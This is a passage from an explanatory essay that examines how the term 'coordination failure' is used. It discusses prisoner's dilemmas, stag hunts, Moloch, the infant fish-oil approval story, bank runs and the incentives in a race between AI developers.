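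Some answers change with the time horizon. The ten boat owners could keep an agreement over many seasons because a cheat would face retaliation. The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, would not call their agreement self-enforcing. He uses that term only when a party that breaks the agreement loses at once through its own act, like the farmer whose early seed the birds eat, rather than later through others' response. He also doubted that states could rely on retaliation, because a state that may not survive can't count on the game continuing indefinitely.

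Other answers depend on who counts as a party. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects each confess in the hope of a lighter sentence, and both do worse than if both had kept quiet. As Stein notes, the rest of society is content with that result. In the opposite case, the AI firms that face a low yearly risk are content to race, while everyone else bears much of the danger.

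In the AI race, a small rise in the risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Just past that point, though, each side must still be nearly certain that its rival will refrain from racing before it will do the same, so an agreement is only slightly easier to reach.

### Reasons to use the term broadly

LessWrong's reference page *Coordination / Cooperation*, by Ruby, describes coordination as the challenge of choosing actions jointly to reach a good outcome, and adds that many failures of civilization are failures of coordination. *Coordination Problems*, a Farnam Street article for general readers, goes further by calling the prisoner's dilemma a coordination failure and grouping it with bank runs, doping in sport, nuclear arsenals and academic publishing.

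One argument for using the term broadly is that people in all these situations need some way to act together. Even a fine for extra fishing trips requires the owners, or a government, to agree on the amount and pay an inspector. Another argument is that people usually notice a problem before they understand it. A broad term lets them discuss it while they find out whether it is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

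A broad term can also direct attention to the structure of a situation instead of to villains. Alexander (2014) made this case in *Meditations on Moloch*, named after a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage reproduced in *Notes From Moloch*, he asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and gives Ginsberg's answer, Moloch. Alexander doesn't believe in the demon, but thinks that picturing the system as an agent makes it clear that the system isn't one. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded from the essay that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one".

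The essay describes what Alexander calls multipolar traps, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever sacrifices something else of value. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen scenarios. In one, fishermen would all benefit from using filters but can't punish those who don't. Suppose there are ten fishermen, and a filter costs its owner 3 and is worth 1 to each of the ten. Any fisherman who installs one then loses 2. If an angry public forced out a greedy fisherman who refused to install a filter, it would achieve little unless his replacement was willing to take that loss for everyone else's benefit.

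Alexander's question assumes that everyone hates the system, which is often untrue. Researchers submit their work to expensive journals because their careers depend on it, and Farnam Street says the arrangement harms "everyone except the journals". The publishers earn money from it and can be expected to defend it. Looking for structural causes helps when it prevents a pointless search for villains, but reformers still need to know who will oppose them.

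### When the same word suggests the wrong remedy

Farnam Street recommends making a change as visible as possible, so that everyone knows everyone else knows. That would help in Palanpur, and it might help researchers abandon a journal together, since each could publish elsewhere without harm if the whole field moved. It would help much less with doping. Sports authorities have already banned it, and every athlete knows this, but an athlete who is sure the others are clean can still win by cheating, so the authorities need better tests.

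The remedies overlap more than this example suggests, because a fine can work in both games. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma where joint cooperation gives each player 2, fining every defector 2 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. A believable promise to cooperate works only in the stag hunt. Someone who can't tell which game people are playing could therefore choose the fine, but would need inspectors and the authority to punish. Only in the stag hunt could the players later abolish the fine and keep cooperating, as the laboratory firms did after their bonus fell.

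Calling a dispute a coordination failure can also mean assuming the answer to a factual question. Applied to the AI race, the term suggests that developers agree about the danger and lack only a way to act on it, but Barnett and Shulman disagreed about whether that is true.

Readers may also conclude that a problem is hopeless. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, says Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests assuming 95 per cent instead. If that means people give others' losses about a twentieth of the weight of their own, they would avoid only acts that harm others roughly twenty times as much as they benefit themselves. An extra fishing trip earned its owner 10 and cost the others 15, so a 95 per cent selfish owner would still go.

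Mowshowitz objects that the despair assumes perfect competition, in which anyone who refuses to sacrifice something for an advantage loses to someone who makes the sacrifice. Real competition usually leaves some room to refuse, and institutions such as courts and food inspectors work reasonably well. These are better reasons for hope than a little altruism.

### Coordination and collaboration

Political scientists who study relations between states distinguish coordination from collaboration. Stein uses "coordination" for situations in which the parties want to avoid the same outcome but may prefer different ways of avoiding it. A convention is enough in these situations, because a party that breaks it suffers immediately, like a driver who runs a red light. He uses "collaboration" for the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which the parties must watch for cheating and make sure everyone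 complies.

Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action, when coordination games have very different properties. Popular writers now make the opposite mistake of calling every collective action problem a coordination problem, which also hides the difference. The two problems may also differ in seriousness. James Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, summarizes this literature as finding that cooperation is harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and implying that these situations are more common and more fundamental in international politics.

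The stag hunt, the main example of a coordination failure in the narrow sense, fits neither of Stein's categories. He thinks parties who know one another's preferences will converge on the outcome they all like best. At most they may want some reassurance, which he says extradition treaties provide. The Texas students knew everyone's payoffs, but all seven large groups still fell to the lowest effort level. Stein's expectation is more reasonable for two states that deal with each other repeatedly, since pairs that stayed together mostly reached the highest level.

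Stein also identifies a mixed case in which one party gains by defecting whatever the other does, while the other would cooperate if it could trust the first. This fits the two governments that put the risk from AI at 5 and 20 per cent. A treaty between them has to restrain the less worried government and prove to the more worried one that its counterpart is complying, so neither "coordination" nor "collaboration" alone describes what the treaty must do.

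### One failure with several causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes three reasons institutions leave obvious improvements unmade, which can occur together. Some decisions belong to people who would gain little by helping those affected. Some decision-makers can't learn what others know, because they can't tell a sound warning from the many unsound ones. And some systems are in a worse equilibrium than another they could be in. Yudkowsky also calls the prisoner's dilemma a coordination problem, but uses a separate term, "inferior equilibrium", for the narrow case of a system that could be in a better equilibrium.

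Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies whose digestive systems don't work, so doctors must feed them through a vein. The standard American fluid contained soybean oil, and many babies developed liver disease, which could kill them. A fluid made with fish oil seemed to help, but most American hospitals didn't have it. He quotes a comparison in which 3 of 42 babies given fish oil died, against 12 of 49 given soybean oil.

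The story is broadly right but wrong in some details. According to Scott Alexander, in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, a European company, Fresenius, already sold the new formula abroad as Omegaven, whereas Yudkowsky says that Boston Children's Hospital developed it. Alexander was checking a version he had published, and relied mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the hospital pharmacist who did most to get the fluid approved. In 2002 the hospital asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to import Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy, and received it within 48 hours. In 2004 a newborn with liver disease recovered on Omegaven.

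Gura and her colleagues wrote almost 20 grant proposals for further research, but outside funders told them that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame. Journals showed little interest in their case reports. In 2006 the FDA paid for a small randomized trial, which Alexander says found that Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four. Other hospitals considered one small trial too weak to be persuasive, but the Boston doctors were convinced that giving soybean oil to a control group would be unethical. When a researcher in Hong Kong tried to run another trial, parents demanded Omegaven for their babies, which ended the comparison.

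Fresenius saw no profit in seeking approval for a cheap product that treated a rare disease. It applied in 2012, after Gura's team had campaigned in the media, and the FDA approved the fluid in 2018. Fourteen years passed between the first recovery from liver disease and approval, and for the first eight of them nobody had applied.

The evidence that Omegaven works is suggestive but not conclusive. Alexander cites a Cochrane review that judged the formal evidence poor because it found only one weak study. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, nevertheless recommends the fluid for some infants with liver disease. His estimate that hundreds to thousands of babies died unnecessarily depends on the small studies being right.

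Two of Yudkowsky's causes are easy to find here. The company would have paid for an application that mainly benefited the babies, and the Boston doctors couldn't convince others of what they had seen. An inferior equilibrium is harder to find. Yudkowsky attributes the lack of a large study partly to journals and universities that reward discoveries over repeat studies, and that no scientist can safely defy alone. Gura's account suggests a simpler reason, the ethics of the control group. Suppose also that approval would have cost the company 5 million and earned it 2 million. A grant would have changed its decision, but assurance that every hospital would buy the fluid would not, because the company would still have lost 3 million.

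Alexander's check supports his earlier argument about villains, because he judges the FDA's staff fairly favorably and blames the cost and length of the approval process they have to administer. But that process is based on law, so a legislature could change it without waiting for every company, hospital and journal to act together. "Coordination failure" therefore describes this case poorly, although the book's list of causes helps to show why.

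### Five conditions and a bank

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, tries to define the hardest cases exactly. It calls them "structural tragedies" and requires five conditions:

1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
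4. Everyone is better off if all show restraint than if none does.
5. Serious obstacles prevent enforcement.

The last condition is a useful addition because parties who can sign an enforceable contract can escape a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan says that bank runs and nine other problems, including climate change and AI governance, meet all five conditions.

Bank runs generally don't meet the third condition, which requires that a depositor benefit from withdrawing whatever the others do. A patient depositor at a sound bank gains by waiting if enough others wait too. Dasdan himself writes that each depositor benefits from withdrawing "if others might withdraw", which makes the benefit depend on what others do. He also proves that a game meeting all five conditions has only one equilibrium, but the central result of the Diamond and Dybvig model he cites is that the bank has two. He says in the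 proof that without the third condition, joint restraint may also be an equilibrium.

The condition can hold for a weaker bank. In the next table, the bank with a hundred depositors still promises to pay 1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and only the value of each unit it has invested changes.

| Value of each unit | Withdrawing best whatever others do? | Depositors worse off on average in a run? |
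|---|---|---|
| 1 if sold now, 1.50 if held | No | Yes |
| 1 if sold now, 1.08 if held | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 now or later | Yes | No |

When the value at the end is 1.08, each patient depositor gets about 1.05 if they all wait, but could get 1.10 by withdrawing alone. If everyone runs, they get 1.00 on average. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises only when the value at the end is between about 1.03 and 1.13. A stronger bank does not meet Dasdan's third condition. When the value is 0.80, the fourth condition is not met, because the depositors are dividing a loss that has already happened.

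Dasdan also rates each condition's intensity and combines the ratings into a "Tragedy Index", which he presents as a rough guide. Bank runs score 1,000, the same as climate change, although deposit insurance prevents most runs by insured depositors and climate change has no comparable remedy. Dasdan answers that insurance removes a condition, which brings the score to zero. If so, the score for an unsolved problem is little indication of how hard it will be to solve. He describes AI governance as orders of magnitude harder than climate change, but its score is 3,981, about four times as high.

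The paper also shows how far the meanings of the term have diverged. For Dasdan, a coordination failure requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do. Tyran's definition requires a second equilibrium, which Dasdan's condition rules out, so no game can meet both definitions.

### Naming the obstacle beside the term

Writers can keep the broad term if they say what prevents coordination. A run on a sound bank is then a coordination failure caused by doubt, and overfishing in a single season is one caused by incentives. If a case has several causes, writers can name them all. *A taxonomy of coordination problems* recommends a similar approach, keeping the broad category but dividing it into five types of obstacle because they need different solutions.

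"Conflict" is a better term than "coordination failure" if some people would lose from the alternative and nobody proposes to compensate them. "Mistake" is better if accurate information alone would end the harm. Where the answer depends on the parties or the period, the writer should also specify those. For example, "a coordination failure among the boat owners" makes it clear that the claim doesn't account for the interests of people who buy the fish.

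This makes for longer sentences and weaker headlines, but the main difficulty is that the writer has to diagnose the problem. For the AI slowdown, nobody yet knows whether the companies would keep an agreement they trusted, so an honest writer would have to say that the obstacle is unknown. A confident label can also do more damage than a vague one, for example if it leads organizers to hold a public pledge against cutting and stop asking what the families believe.
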